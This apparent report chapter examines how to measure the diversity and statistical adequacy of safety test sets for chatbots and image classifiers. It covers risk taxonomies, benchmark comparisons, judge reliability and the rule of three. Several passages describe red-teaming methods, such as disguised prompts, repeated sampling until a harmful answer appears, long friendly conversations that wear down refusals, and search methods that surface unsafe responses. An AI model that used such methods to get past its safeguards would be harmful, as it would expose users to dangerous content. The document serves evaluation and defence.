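Computing the score separately within each risk category solves this problem. For the chatbot, this means measuring how much the prompts that ask for help with poisoning differ from one another. For the classifier, it means doing the same with the images of pedestrians at night in the rain. In the worked example, the whole test scored 10 even though the prompts within each kind counted as copies of one prompt. Each kind on its own would have scored 1, which is the figure a safety team needs.

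The team therefore still needs a list, but only of risks rather than of every condition that might matter. It must also choose a similarity function that suits the risk. If the team is worried that the chatbot complies when somebody puts a request inside a story, an embedding that reflects only the topic won't show whether the poisoning prompts include any stories.

### Different measures can rank the same data differently

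Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They divided diversity into *variety* (the number of categories), *balance* between the categories, and *disparity* (how different the categories are from one another). For each component, they built five datasets of 10,000 items each, in which only that component increased from one dataset to the next. A good measure should rank the five from least to most diverse. They ran these tests on simulated points and on sentences from Wikipedia, and repeated each test five times.

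Six measures came close to perfect on the simulated points, but none did on the Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did about half as well on Wikipedia as on the simulated data. When datasets were ordered by disparity, the logarithm of the determinant, which is geometric diversity in another form, had an average correlation with the right order of 1.00 on the simulated data and 0.24 on Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which links the items into a network before scoring it, did best overall. Su and colleagues recommend it when no single component matters most, with the Vendi score as the next choice.

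No measure responded to only one component. If a chatbot's test set scores higher after prompts are added, the new prompts may cover more harms, or they may even out the number of prompts for each harm already covered. The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected variety and balance poorly with one model, detected both reasonably well with another, and detected only balance well with a third. All the natural text was single sentences from English Wikipedia, so these rankings may not hold for long or harmful prompts.

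*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example closer to safety testing. It looks for unsafe answers by generating many responses to each harmful request, then measures how diverse the unsafe responses are. Plain sampling draws the responses independently, so most of them are near-identical refusals. The paper's own method, PDPS, starts 1,024 short partial responses, repeatedly discards those that are unlikely or too similar to others, and finishes only the ones that remain. The table shows some of the results for the model Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with 64 finished responses per request.

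| Measure | Plain sampling | PDPS | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.31 | 0.29 | Plain sampling |
| Self-BLEU, up to four-word sequences (lower is more diverse) | 0.17 | 0.19 | Plain sampling |
| Entropy of single words | 5.12 | 5.29 | PDPS |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.27 | 0.31 | PDPS |
| BERTScore distance, which also uses embeddings | 0.27 | 0.29 | PDPS |

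Hajra and colleagues argue that the word-overlap measures mostly reflect local differences in wording, while the embedding measures are better at capturing meaning. That is plausible, but PDPS selects responses for their distance in an embedding space, so an embedding measure is likely to favour it. Each method's average also covers a different set of requests, because it includes only those for which the method found at least two unsafe responses. Plain sampling found at least one unsafe response for 18 of 100 requests, and PDPS did for 81. The differences in the table are small enough for this mismatch in requests to matter.

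For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, however, all nine measures in the study favoured PDPS on all four sets of requests. When measures disagree, a team could report whichever one makes its test look better, so it should choose the measure before it sees the results and explain why that measure fits the risk.

### Do more diverse tests find more failures?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether more diverse test sets reveal more faults in image classifiers. They used four public datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and house numbers) and five types of neural network, in six pairings. For each pairing, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They measured each set's diversity using features extracted by VGG-16, a separate image model, and compared it with the number of faults the set revealed.

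A neural network has no faulty line of code, so the researchers had to define what counts as a fault. They grouped the misclassified images into clusters by their VGG-16 features, their correct labels and the network's wrong answers, and counted each cluster as one fault. To check this, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one cluster and tested them on the rest of it. The networks got 67% and 69% of those images right on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters, so the clusters seem to represent partly separate problems.

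Six pairings and five sizes gave 30 comparisons for each measure. Geometric diversity had a positive, statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in all 30 comparisons, while the standard deviation had one in only 10. A third measure, based on how well a set of images compresses, didn't rise reliably as new classes of image were added. It also took about an hour for 100 images, so the study dropped it.

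The result for geometric diversity is consistent, but the relationship is weak. The reported correlations for individual networks are mostly between 0.25 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in diversity account for about 9% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults, so a team could easily pick the more diverse of two test sets and find fewer faults.

The evidence is also partly circular, because the same VGG-16 features define both diversity and faults. A test set spread widely across those features will tend to cover more clusters in them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for one form of this problem by clustering all the test images, including the correctly classified ones. Sets that covered more of these general clusters did not reveal more faults, which is reassuring, but they checked only two of the six pairings. In preliminary experiments, they also found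 no significant correlation between diversity and the share of misclassified images, so diversity seems to help testers find different kinds of mistakes rather than more mistakes.

They compared diversity with *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's artificial neurons that a test set activates above some threshold. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Later variants count finer ranges of activity, or measure how far activity departs from what the training data produces.

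The evidence for coverage measures comes mainly from *adversarial* inputs, which somebody has altered to fool the network. As Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe, the inventors of most coverage measures tested them on such inputs, and coverage rises when a test set contains them. But several later studies found no strong correlation between coverage and mistakes on natural images. Others found that retraining a network on inputs chosen for high coverage did not make it more robust to attack. A few inputs can also usually achieve high neuron coverage, so a high score is weak evidence that a test was thorough.

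Their own results support the critics. Basic neuron coverage had a significant positive correlation with faults in 2 of 30 comparisons, and for six versions that were more elaborate, the count ranged from 0 to 5. The total was 18 of 210 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about five. Coverage also requires access to the inside of the network, which an outside assessor may not have, while geometric diversity requires only the images.

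*DeepGD* (2023) builds on this work with a method that selects test images by both their geometric diversity and the network's uncertainty about them. The method revealed more faults than nine other selection methods. This is useful to a tester who can label only a few hundred images, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, since the network is more likely to misclassify images it is uncertain about anyway.

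The study by Hajra and colleagues is a rare test with language models, although it varies the responses rather than the prompts. It compares plain sampling with PDPS, which selects partial responses for diversity. With 64 finished responses per request, PDPS found an unsafe answer for 96% of requests and plain sampling found one for 70%, averaged over four models and four sets of requests. But PDPS had 1,024 partial responses to choose from, so the difference isn't due to diversity alone. Plain sampling did about as well as PDPS when it produced 1,024 full responses. Selecting for diversity mainly saved computing time, because it avoided finishing hundreds of similar refusals.

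These results justify using diversity to choose which tests to run when time or money is short. They don't establish a diversity score above which a test set would find most of the failures. None of these studies tested a pedestrian detector or varied a chatbot's test prompts by their Vendi score.

### What would a validated claim of diversity need?

Most people who describe a dataset as diverse have not measured it in any of these ways. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets in *Position*, all of which their makers presented as more diverse. The makers of only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Of 21 datasets collected in the real world, 13 lacked information on who collected the data, where, or when. For 48.5% of all the datasets, the makers evaluated the data by how well a model performed with it. This can measure the wrong thing, since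 a model may do well by learning a shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues borrow their remedy from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstract things such as intelligence. The dataset's makers should first define the diversity they want and explain why they want it. For the chatbot, the definition might read: "Our poisoning prompts differ in the pretext the user gives, because the chatbot may refuse a direct request and accept a disguised one."

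They then need *indicators*, things someone can observe and count. For the chatbot, these might be pretexts (a novel, a chemistry lesson, a worried parent), with a rule for assigning each prompt to one. The rule matters because the same word can refer to different measurements. Zhao and colleagues found that one dataset with "diverse" weather used nine categories and another used three.

*Reliability* means that repeating the measurement gives a consistent result. Two people who label the pretexts independently should mostly agree, and a second batch of prompts collected in the same way should be about as diverse as the first. A difference between batches doesn't prove that the method is unreliable, since an event such as an election may have changed what people write about on Reddit in the meantime.

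*Validity* means that the measurement captures diversity as defined, and Zhao and colleagues recommend two checks for it. One is *convergent validity*, which means that different measures of the same thing agree. If the team counts more pretexts in one set of poisoning prompts than in another of the same size, the first set should usually have a higher Vendi score too, and its score should stay higher with another suitable embedding model. Agreement between two embedding models alone is weaker evidence, because both embeddings may reflect only the topic and not the pretext.

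A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not track things unrelated to the definition. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a dataset of questions about pictures, which was meant to contain varied questions. A model could answer "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" and often be right without using the picture, so the type of question was tied to the answer. The chatbot's team could run a similar check by making some of its prompts longer or more polite without changing the pretext. If the diversity score rises as much as it does when the team adds a new pretext, the score is not evidence that the prompts differ in the way that matters for the risk.

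## How are safety tests of language models spread across risk categories?

A diversity score for a chatbot's test prompts is most useful when testers compute it separately for each risk, which requires a list of risks. For language models, that list is usually a *risk taxonomy*, which names categories of harm and defines an unsafe answer in each. Testers write prompts for every category and report how often the model answers safely.

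AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops standard tests for AI. Version 1.0 has 12 categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five concern non-physical harm: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some contexts, so a company can switch them off where they don't apply.

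### A list of harms in place of an ODD

A risk taxonomy classifies the harms a system's outputs could do, rather than limiting its inputs as an operational design domain (ODD) does. This is more practical for chatbots because people can type anything into them. Under AILuminate's rules, annotators therefore judge the answer and use the prompt only as context. A racist answer to a prompt about fraud fails, even though the prompt wasn't written to test for racism.

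A taxonomy does this job less well than an ODD. A car can disable self-driving outside its ODD, but a chatbot whose taxonomy leaves out gambling will still get questions about gambling, and tests based on that taxonomy won't show how it answers them. A taxonomy is also too easy to cover, since 12 prompts, one per category, would cover all of AILuminate's.

A taxonomy comes closer to an ODD when testers write it for one application. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, did this. The paper advises an organisation to collect risks from published lists and laws, work out which matter for its product, and check the result with its legal, product, technical and compliance teams. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, can't accept wrong technical answers but may not worry about hateful content, which is unacceptable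 in a companion chatbot even though some errors are tolerable there.

GovTech's taxonomy has 12 subcategories in three groups: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It includes political content because the public expects a government chatbot to be impartial. Testers would skip the medical-advice tests for a biology tutoring chatbot, since it is supposed to discuss medicine.

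Goh and colleagues also recommend leaving out abstract concerns such as existential risk. That advice suits a government information service, but not a developer that has signed the EU's code of practice, which lists loss of control as a risk to assess.

Tests that don't fit the application can distort its score. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) give the example of a banking chatbot tested with prompts unrelated to banking. They propose separate scores for prompts within and outside the application's subject. A safety team should want both, because the bank's customers may ask about other things.

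Other taxonomies start from rules or from real use. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) wrote ten policies based on research, model providers' usage rules and laws such as the AI Act. AIR-Bench 2024 also takes its categories from regulations and policies, but Goh and colleagues object that it tests models without the instructions and filters that surround them in a product.

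Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, ran a clustering program on 100,000 user queries. The clusters were most distinct when there were ten, and these became the categories of the SaLAD benchmark. They are areas of life, such as food, travel and health, so the list resembles an operational design domain (ODD) more than a list of harms. It reflects what people ask, but a harm that hardly anyone asks about, such as making nerve gas, is unlikely to get its own category.

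### What the suites contain

The table compares five suites. One of them, VLSafetyBencher, automatically builds tests for models that accept images as well as text (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, 2026).

| Suite | Categories | Size | Form | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12 | 1,000 prompts per category in each of two sets | Text, one turn | Three suppliers |
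| GovTech Singapore | 12 subcategories | 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones | Text, including Singlish | In-house, with attack templates for the harder prompts |
| Contreras | 10 | 20 to 25 prompts per category after checks | English text | An AI system working from the policies |
| VLSafetyBencher | 6, divided into 20 | 4,000 items | Image and question | Existing datasets, social media and generated images, with questions by a model |
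| SaLAD | 10 areas of life | 2,013 items, about 200 per area | Image and question | Queries based on real use, with real photographs |

The number of prompts can overstate their variety. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts were made by applying attack templates to its 1,600 basic ones, an average of 21 versions per basic request. They test whether disguising a request changes the answer, but they add no new requests. AILuminate's suppliers could also write variants of one prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 AILuminate prompts for realism, at most 750 in all, across four languages.

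MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official set of 12,000 prompts secret and lets developers practise on another 12,000. This resembles the split between verification and development data, but MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool. A developer who tunes a model on the practice set could therefore fit it to the three suppliers' habits of phrasing, which would raise both the practice score and the official score. MLCommons can rotate reserve prompts into the official set to look for signs of this.

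A test suite can also cover a few risks in depth instead of covering many. AILuminate's weapons category spreads 1,000 official prompts over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI wrote 600 questions on chemistry alone for its DualChem benchmark. These are realistic questions, such as how to synthesise a particular substance, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, a behaviour that openly harmful requests would not have revealed. At the other extreme, Srivastava and colleagues report that S-Eval has eight main risk dimensions and more than 100 sub-risks. Its prompts are in two languages.

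### The same answer can pass one suite and fail another

Taxonomy designers disagree about what counts as harm, so they can judge the same answer differently. The table applies the published rules to five invented cases.

| Answer from the chatbot | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a raid | AILuminate, which makes an exception for stories | Probably Contreras, whose policy on crime allows no exception for fiction |
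| A joke that accountants are stupid | AILuminate, since a profession is not a sensitive characteristic | GovTech, as an insult |
| A summary of today's debate in Singapore's parliament | AILuminate, which has no category for it | GovTech, as political content |
| Poor advice about a medicine, with a warning to consult a doctor | AILuminate, which checks for the warning and not for accuracy | SaLAD, if the answer ignores the danger |
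| A bare refusal to say whether a dose is safe | Contreras, who counts refusals as safe | SaLAD, which requires an explanation of the danger |

Each of these rules has some justification. A novelist needs the robbery scene, and a government service has good reason to avoid jokes about accountants. The last two rows are more troubling for a safety case because they concern someone who might take the medicine. Under AILuminate's rule, annotators don't have to judge medical facts, but an answer still fails if it calls something dangerous categorically safe. SaLAD's rule comes closer to measuring whether the user would be protected.

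Categories with similar names can also give different results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered fewer than half of Contreras's "privacy and impersonation" prompts safely, but its safety rate was 98.7% on the "privacy" items that Zhu and colleagues used. The tests differ in format and prompts, but definitions probably matter too. Contreras treats impersonating a public figure as a violation and acknowledges that developers may see it as satire. A safety case that reports a privacy score should therefore include the definition of privacy used.

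### Diversity within a category

Prompts in one category can still be nearly identical. Goh and colleagues recommend varying the content, structure and source of the prompts for each risk. For hateful content, varying the content means targeting groups of different ages, sexes, races and religions, including majorities as well as minorities. Varying the structure means changing how the user phrases the request. A user can ask for a list of reasons to deny a minority the vote, ask whether there is a way to keep that minority from voting, or state that the minority shouldn't be allowed to vote. Prompts can come from public datasets, social media, staff, language models or real users, and mixing these sources keeps one writer's style from dominating.

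They also want prompts that suit the local context. GovTech includes prompts in Singlish, a colloquial English that borrows from Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil, and takes its definition of a protected group from Singapore's fair employment law. A model trained mostly on Western text might miss a threat or an insult that a Singaporean would recognise.

Test prompts should also vary in difficulty, from direct requests to wordplay and known techniques for getting around refusals. On AILuminate, several leading models earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but every model tested did worse when testers disguised the prompts, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). MLCommons explains that the draft of a separate benchmark for such attacks keeps AILuminate's hazard taxonomy. Two tests can therefore cover the same categories and produce quite different results.

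Goh and colleagues limit this variety by requiring each prompt to target a single risk and have a clear meaning. "How to beat someone" is a poor test of violence because it might be about winning at chess. The rule makes failures easier to trace to a risk, but they acknowledge that the test can't show what happens when two risks occur together.

Conversation length is the dimension these suites cover least. AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, which MLCommons says leaves out hazards that need a longer context, such as bias. GovTech lists longer conversations as future work. A chatbot that refuses to give a poison recipe at first but provides it after ten friendly messages would pass both tests.

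Combining these dimensions soon produces many combinations to test. Suppose the chatbot's team varies its poisoning tests over three structures, four languages, three levels of difficulty, and short or long conversations. That gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations for this one risk, more than the 20 to 25 prompts Contreras has for each policy. Pairwise coverage needs only 12 well-chosen conversations. The team should also test any larger combination it has identified as a risk, such as a long conversation in Portuguese with a disguised request.

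### A selection rule that combines categories with distance

A team with a large pool of prompts can use a program to choose a varied test set. Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark this way. A series of AI agents cleaned the data, wrote questions about the images, and altered both to add variety. The last agent then chose 4,000 items one at a time.

For each candidate $s$, the program measures how much $s$ would even out the categories and how far it lies from the nearest item already in the set $S$. With $K$ categories, the diversity score is the average of the two:

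$$D(s) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{H(S \cup \{s\}) - H(S)}{\ln K} + d(s, S)\right).$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the categories and $d(s, S)$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between $s$ and its nearest neighbour in $S$. The entropy term can be negative, because adding to a category that is already large makes the set less even.

Suppose a chatbot's test has three categories and already contains two poisoning prompts and one fraud prompt. Its entropy is 0.637. The distances in the table are invented.

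| Candidate | Distance to nearest item | Entropy term | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoning prompt with a new pretext | 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| A second fraud prompt | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| The first hate prompt | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The hate prompt wins narrowly because it opens a new category, although the poisoning prompt differs more from everything in the set.

But diversity makes up only a fifth of the full score:

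$$C(s) = 0.5\,C_{\text{sep}} + 0.3\,C_{\text{harm}} + 0.2\,D(s).$$

$C_{\text{harm}}$ is the average probability that the judges consider the answers harmful. $C_{\text{sep}}$, or separability, is highest when half of the models give a harmful answer and half don't. If one model in ten fails the hate prompt, the prompt's full score is 0.32. A near-copy of a poisoning prompt already in the set, at a distance of 0.05, scores 0.65 if half of the models fail it, so the program would choose the near-copy over the hate prompt.

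This makes sense for ranking models, which was Zhu and colleagues' aim, but it is much less suitable for a safety case. If every model gave a harmful answer to the hate prompt, a safety team would urgently need to know. Yet separability would be 0 and the prompt would score 0.36, still well below the near-copy.

The entropy term also loses influence as the set grows. If 380 chosen items were spread evenly over 19 of 20 categories, the first item in the empty category would have an entropy term of only about 0.0035, so an item in another category with a slightly greater distance would outrank it. A team that needs every category should set a minimum number of items for each and use the rule only to choose items within categories.

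The results fit this analysis. Without the selection step, the gap between the safest and least safe models shrank from 70 to 40 percentage points, but the benchmark's diversity score fell only from 83.10% to 82.76%. The diversity scores must be on a different scale from the formula's, because the formula could hardly average more than 50% over a set this large. Zhu and colleagues found that giving diversity more weight had little effect on it.

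### Red-teaming that rewards novelty

A fixed test contains only the prompts that somebody put in it. In automated red-teaming, a program keeps generating new prompts and uses the model's answers to decide what to try next. If the program's objective rewards only unsafe answers, it may find one weakness and then submit many variations of it, because the objective doesn't reward trying a different approach.

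Designers can prevent this by also rewarding novelty. They might give the program a higher reward for a successful prompt whose embedding is far from those of its earlier successes, or for one that fills an empty cell in a grid of risks and styles. They should reward novelty only when the answer is unsafe. Otherwise, the program can collect rewards for strange but harmless prompts.

In published comparisons, more varied tests didn't necessarily produce fewer successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt AutoBencher, an automated system that they describe as aiming for successful attacks, and compared it with their own system. On average, models gave harmful answers to 39.3% of AutoBencher's items, which had a diversity score of 79.0%, and to 39.2% of the items from Zhu and colleagues' system, which scored 83.1%. However, they ran AutoBencher themselves and used their own measure of diversity.

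Srivastava and colleagues describe another system, ASTRAL, which generates tests to meet coverage criteria. It found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites, but its prompts are also newly written, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

A study of red-teaming on 100 AI products found that automation increased coverage but people were still indispensable. One reason may be that an automated program can vary only what its designers have set it to measure.

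The share of successful attacks in such a search doesn't estimate how often the chatbot will fail in use, because the program is designed to find prompts that make it fail.

### What an average hides

Contreras tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. The average safety score was 73.2%, with scores ranging from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Scores varied much more between the ten areas of risk than between models.

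| Area | Average score of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% |
| Copyright | 76.6% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% |

The safest model overall scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, while the lowest-ranked model scored 90.9% on misinformation. The average also depends on which areas are tested. Leaving out privacy and impersonation would raise it from 73.2% to 78.7% without making any model safer.

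After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no two models that differed significantly. But that test treated a model's ten scores as repeated measurements of the same thing, so it counted the large differences between areas as random noise. Using the published statistics to remove those differences from the noise raises the ratio of the variation between models to the remaining variation from 1.68 to about 6.4. The 34-point gap between the best and worst models would then be significant, though small gaps would still mean little.

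Contreras works for Aymara, the company that sells the testing tool. The same AI system wrote the prompts and scored the answers, but its scores matched one human rater's on 93% of a sample. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

Two models can have almost the same average rate of harmful answers but opposite weaknesses. The table shows the rates for two of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

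| Model | All items | Bias | Misinformation | Legality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 19.1% | 42.6% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.5% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The overall figure hides the last column, which a company choosing a model to handle customer records would want to know about. An overall score can also hide differences when a test mixes dangerous and harmless questions. On SaLAD, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77% overall, but it got almost all the harmless questions right and only 57% of the dangerous ones.

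An English test also doesn't measure safety in other languages. Contreras tested models only in English but cites research in which models that behaved safely in English broke the rules in languages with less training data. Srivastava and colleagues report that JailBench, a Chinese benchmark with its own taxonomy, uncovered serious weaknesses that tests designed around English had missed.

AILuminate has expanded from English to French and, to a limited extent, Chinese. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes work on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages, with a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. The developers write prompts for each culture instead of simply translating them from English, and native speakers check them. The developers are also adapting the 12 hazard categories, because ideas of harm vary between places.

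Prompts written locally can reveal harms that translated prompts would miss. But if the Hindi and English prompts cover different topics, a lower score in Hindi may mean only that the Hindi questions were harder. The team can use translated pairs to compare languages, as with the Portuguese poison requests, and locally written prompts to look for other harms.

### Who decides whether an answer is unsafe?

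All these scores depend on who or what judges the answers. AILuminate uses a group of language models, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Using several models helps because automated judges disagree. When Lou and colleagues compared possible judges for SaLAD with a majority vote of three people, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority 94% of the time and its newer GPT-5 only 83%.

Judges can also be biased in favour of models like themselves. In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge is less likely to label an answer unsafe if a model from the judge's own family wrote it. A jury of models from one company might then agree closely and miss the same failures.

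Human raters differ for other reasons. AILuminate's guidelines tell annotators to ignore their personal views, apply the written policy and treat a truly ambiguous answer as harmless. This makes the scores easier to repeat, but the benchmark can't show which groups of people would have found an answer harmful. Contreras went further and removed 24 of 250 prompts because their automated scores were inconsistent. The removed prompts included questions about whether to worry about a lump and how to make self-inflicted cuts heal faster. Reasonable people might well disagree about good answers to those questions, so removing them made the scores more consistent but the test less varied.

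DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) treats disagreement among raters as information. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the dataset balances its raters by demographic group and records their gender, race and age. The raters judged conversations for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and violations of safety policy. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports more than 2.5 million ratings for 1,340 conversations, or about 1,900 per conversation. Each rating is an answer to a single question, so each conversation had far fewer raters than ratings.

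DICES has many ratings of each conversation but relatively few conversations, as its creators acknowledge. They left open how many raters a conversation needs and whether a smaller group could capture the same differences. They also could not fully separate sincere disagreement from the effects of careless ratings, badly designed tasks and poor-quality conversations. Lora Aroyo, who helped create DICES, is now helping to lead MLCommons' work on other cultures.

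Adding more raters doesn't settle whose judgement should count. Suppose 100 people read the chatbot's reply about painkillers and 30 call it unsafe, including most of the parents of teenagers. Asking 10,000 people would estimate that share more precisely, but the team would still have to decide whether the reply is acceptable. It would pass under a majority vote but fail under a rule that protects the most worried group. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement, which the team should make before seeing the ratings and explain in the safety case.

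Some judgements don't need a varied public, though. Whether a dose is dangerous is a medical fact, so a pharmacist's answer should count for more than a poll. People with doctorates reviewed DualChem's chemistry questions, and FedScoop reports that the models' severity ratings differed significantly from experts'. But for insults and hate, the harm includes how the targeted people react, so a panel without them lacks relevant evidence.

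## How many test cases does each risk need?

To claim that a system fails in fewer than 1% of the cases that involve a risk, a team needs about 300 independent test cases with no failures. A claim of less than 0.1% requires about 3,000. Both figures follow from the *rule of three*: if a system passes all of $n$ independent tests, its failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

### The rule of three

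Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share $p$ of all poisoning prompts, and testers draw $n$ of those prompts at random. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were above this limit, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability would require an assumption, made before the test, about how likely different failure rates are for the chatbot.

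Suppose the chatbot passes all 1,200 prompts in a test with 100 prompts in each of 12 categories. The limit depends on what the team wants to claim.

| Claim about the failure rate | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over this mix of prompts | 3 / 1,200 | 0.25% |
| One category, chosen in advance | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| Every one of the 12 categories at once | ln(12 / 0.05) / 100 | 5.5% |

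The overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one category. A chatbot that failed on 3% of poisoning prompts and on nothing else would average 0.25% across the 12 categories. If each category's 3% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 12 is wrong can reach 46%. Allowing each limit only a twelfth of that 5% keeps the chance of any error at 5% but raises each limit to 5.5%.

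Published test suites differ widely in the failure rates that a perfect score would rule out. Contreras generated 25 prompts for each policy, so even a perfect score on one policy would leave an upper limit of about 11% on its failure rate. (The $3/n$ shortcut gives 12% because it slightly overestimates the limit for small $n$.) A perfect score on AILuminate's 1,000 official prompts per category would lower the limit to 0.3%. For the road-scene classifier, even the risk-weighted set of 10,000 images had only about 200 pedestrians in night rain. Detecting all of them would give a limit of 1.5%, which is too high to show that the classifier detects at least 99% of such pedestrians.

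One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and a second raises it to $6.3/n$. The classifier's team could therefore support its claim with about 300 pedestrians and no misses, or about 470 and one miss. If the developers retrain the model to fix that miss, they need new test images, because they have now seen the old ones.

### Near-duplicates count for less

The rule of three requires independent cases, meaning that the result on one gives no information about the result on another. Prompts written from the same template tend to pass or fail together, and so do neighbouring frames from the same drive.

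Survey statisticians correct for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. If each template produces $m$ prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is $1{,}000 / (1 + 19 \times 0.3) \approx 149$, so if the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would give. The table compares other test designs at the same correlation.

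| Prompts | Templates | Effective sample size | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 455 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 165 | 1.8% |

The statistical case for diversity within a risk category is that spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates cuts the limit by two-thirds, while writing ten times as many prompts from the same 50 templates barely lowers it.

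The correction is only approximate when a test finds no failures. The formula describes how much a measured failure rate would vary between repeated tests, but the rule of three depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, and the correlation alone doesn't determine that chance. Suppose the correlation is 0.3. If a few of the 50 templates fail about 30% of the time and the rest never fail, a clean result gives a limit of about 1.8%. If the failure rates vary smoothly between templates (following a beta distribution), the limit is about 1.0%. The team also can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, so it has to take the figure from an earlier test or a similar model. A cautious team can count each template as one test, which gives a limit of about 6%.

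Rewordings are not always near-duplicates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A team should therefore measure the correlation for its own prompts rather than assume every rewording is redundant.

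The number of answers per prompt also matters, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When it answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one answer per prompt can estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer, but a determined user can keep asking. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

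### From the test to real use

An upper limit from a test applies only to the mix of cases in that test. Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of ordinary medical questions and on 20% of disguised poisoning requests. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average failure rate of 10.5%. If 99% of real requests are medical questions and 1% are disguised poisoning requests, the rate in use is

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 1.19\%.$$

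The even test overstates the rate almost ninefold, but it would understate the rate if most users were asking about poison. Tests built to find defects have the same problem, and Sahu and Carlan expect measured performance to drop when a team adds good test cases.

*Reweighting* corrects the average. The team multiplies each result by the category's share in use divided by its share in the test, which is 1.98 for the medical questions and 0.02 for the poisoning requests. As with the road images, the team has to know the real shares. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that large weights also make the estimate unstable. If a category makes up 90% of use but only 10 of 1,000 test prompts, each of those prompts has a weight of 90, so a single failure adds nine percentage points to the estimate.

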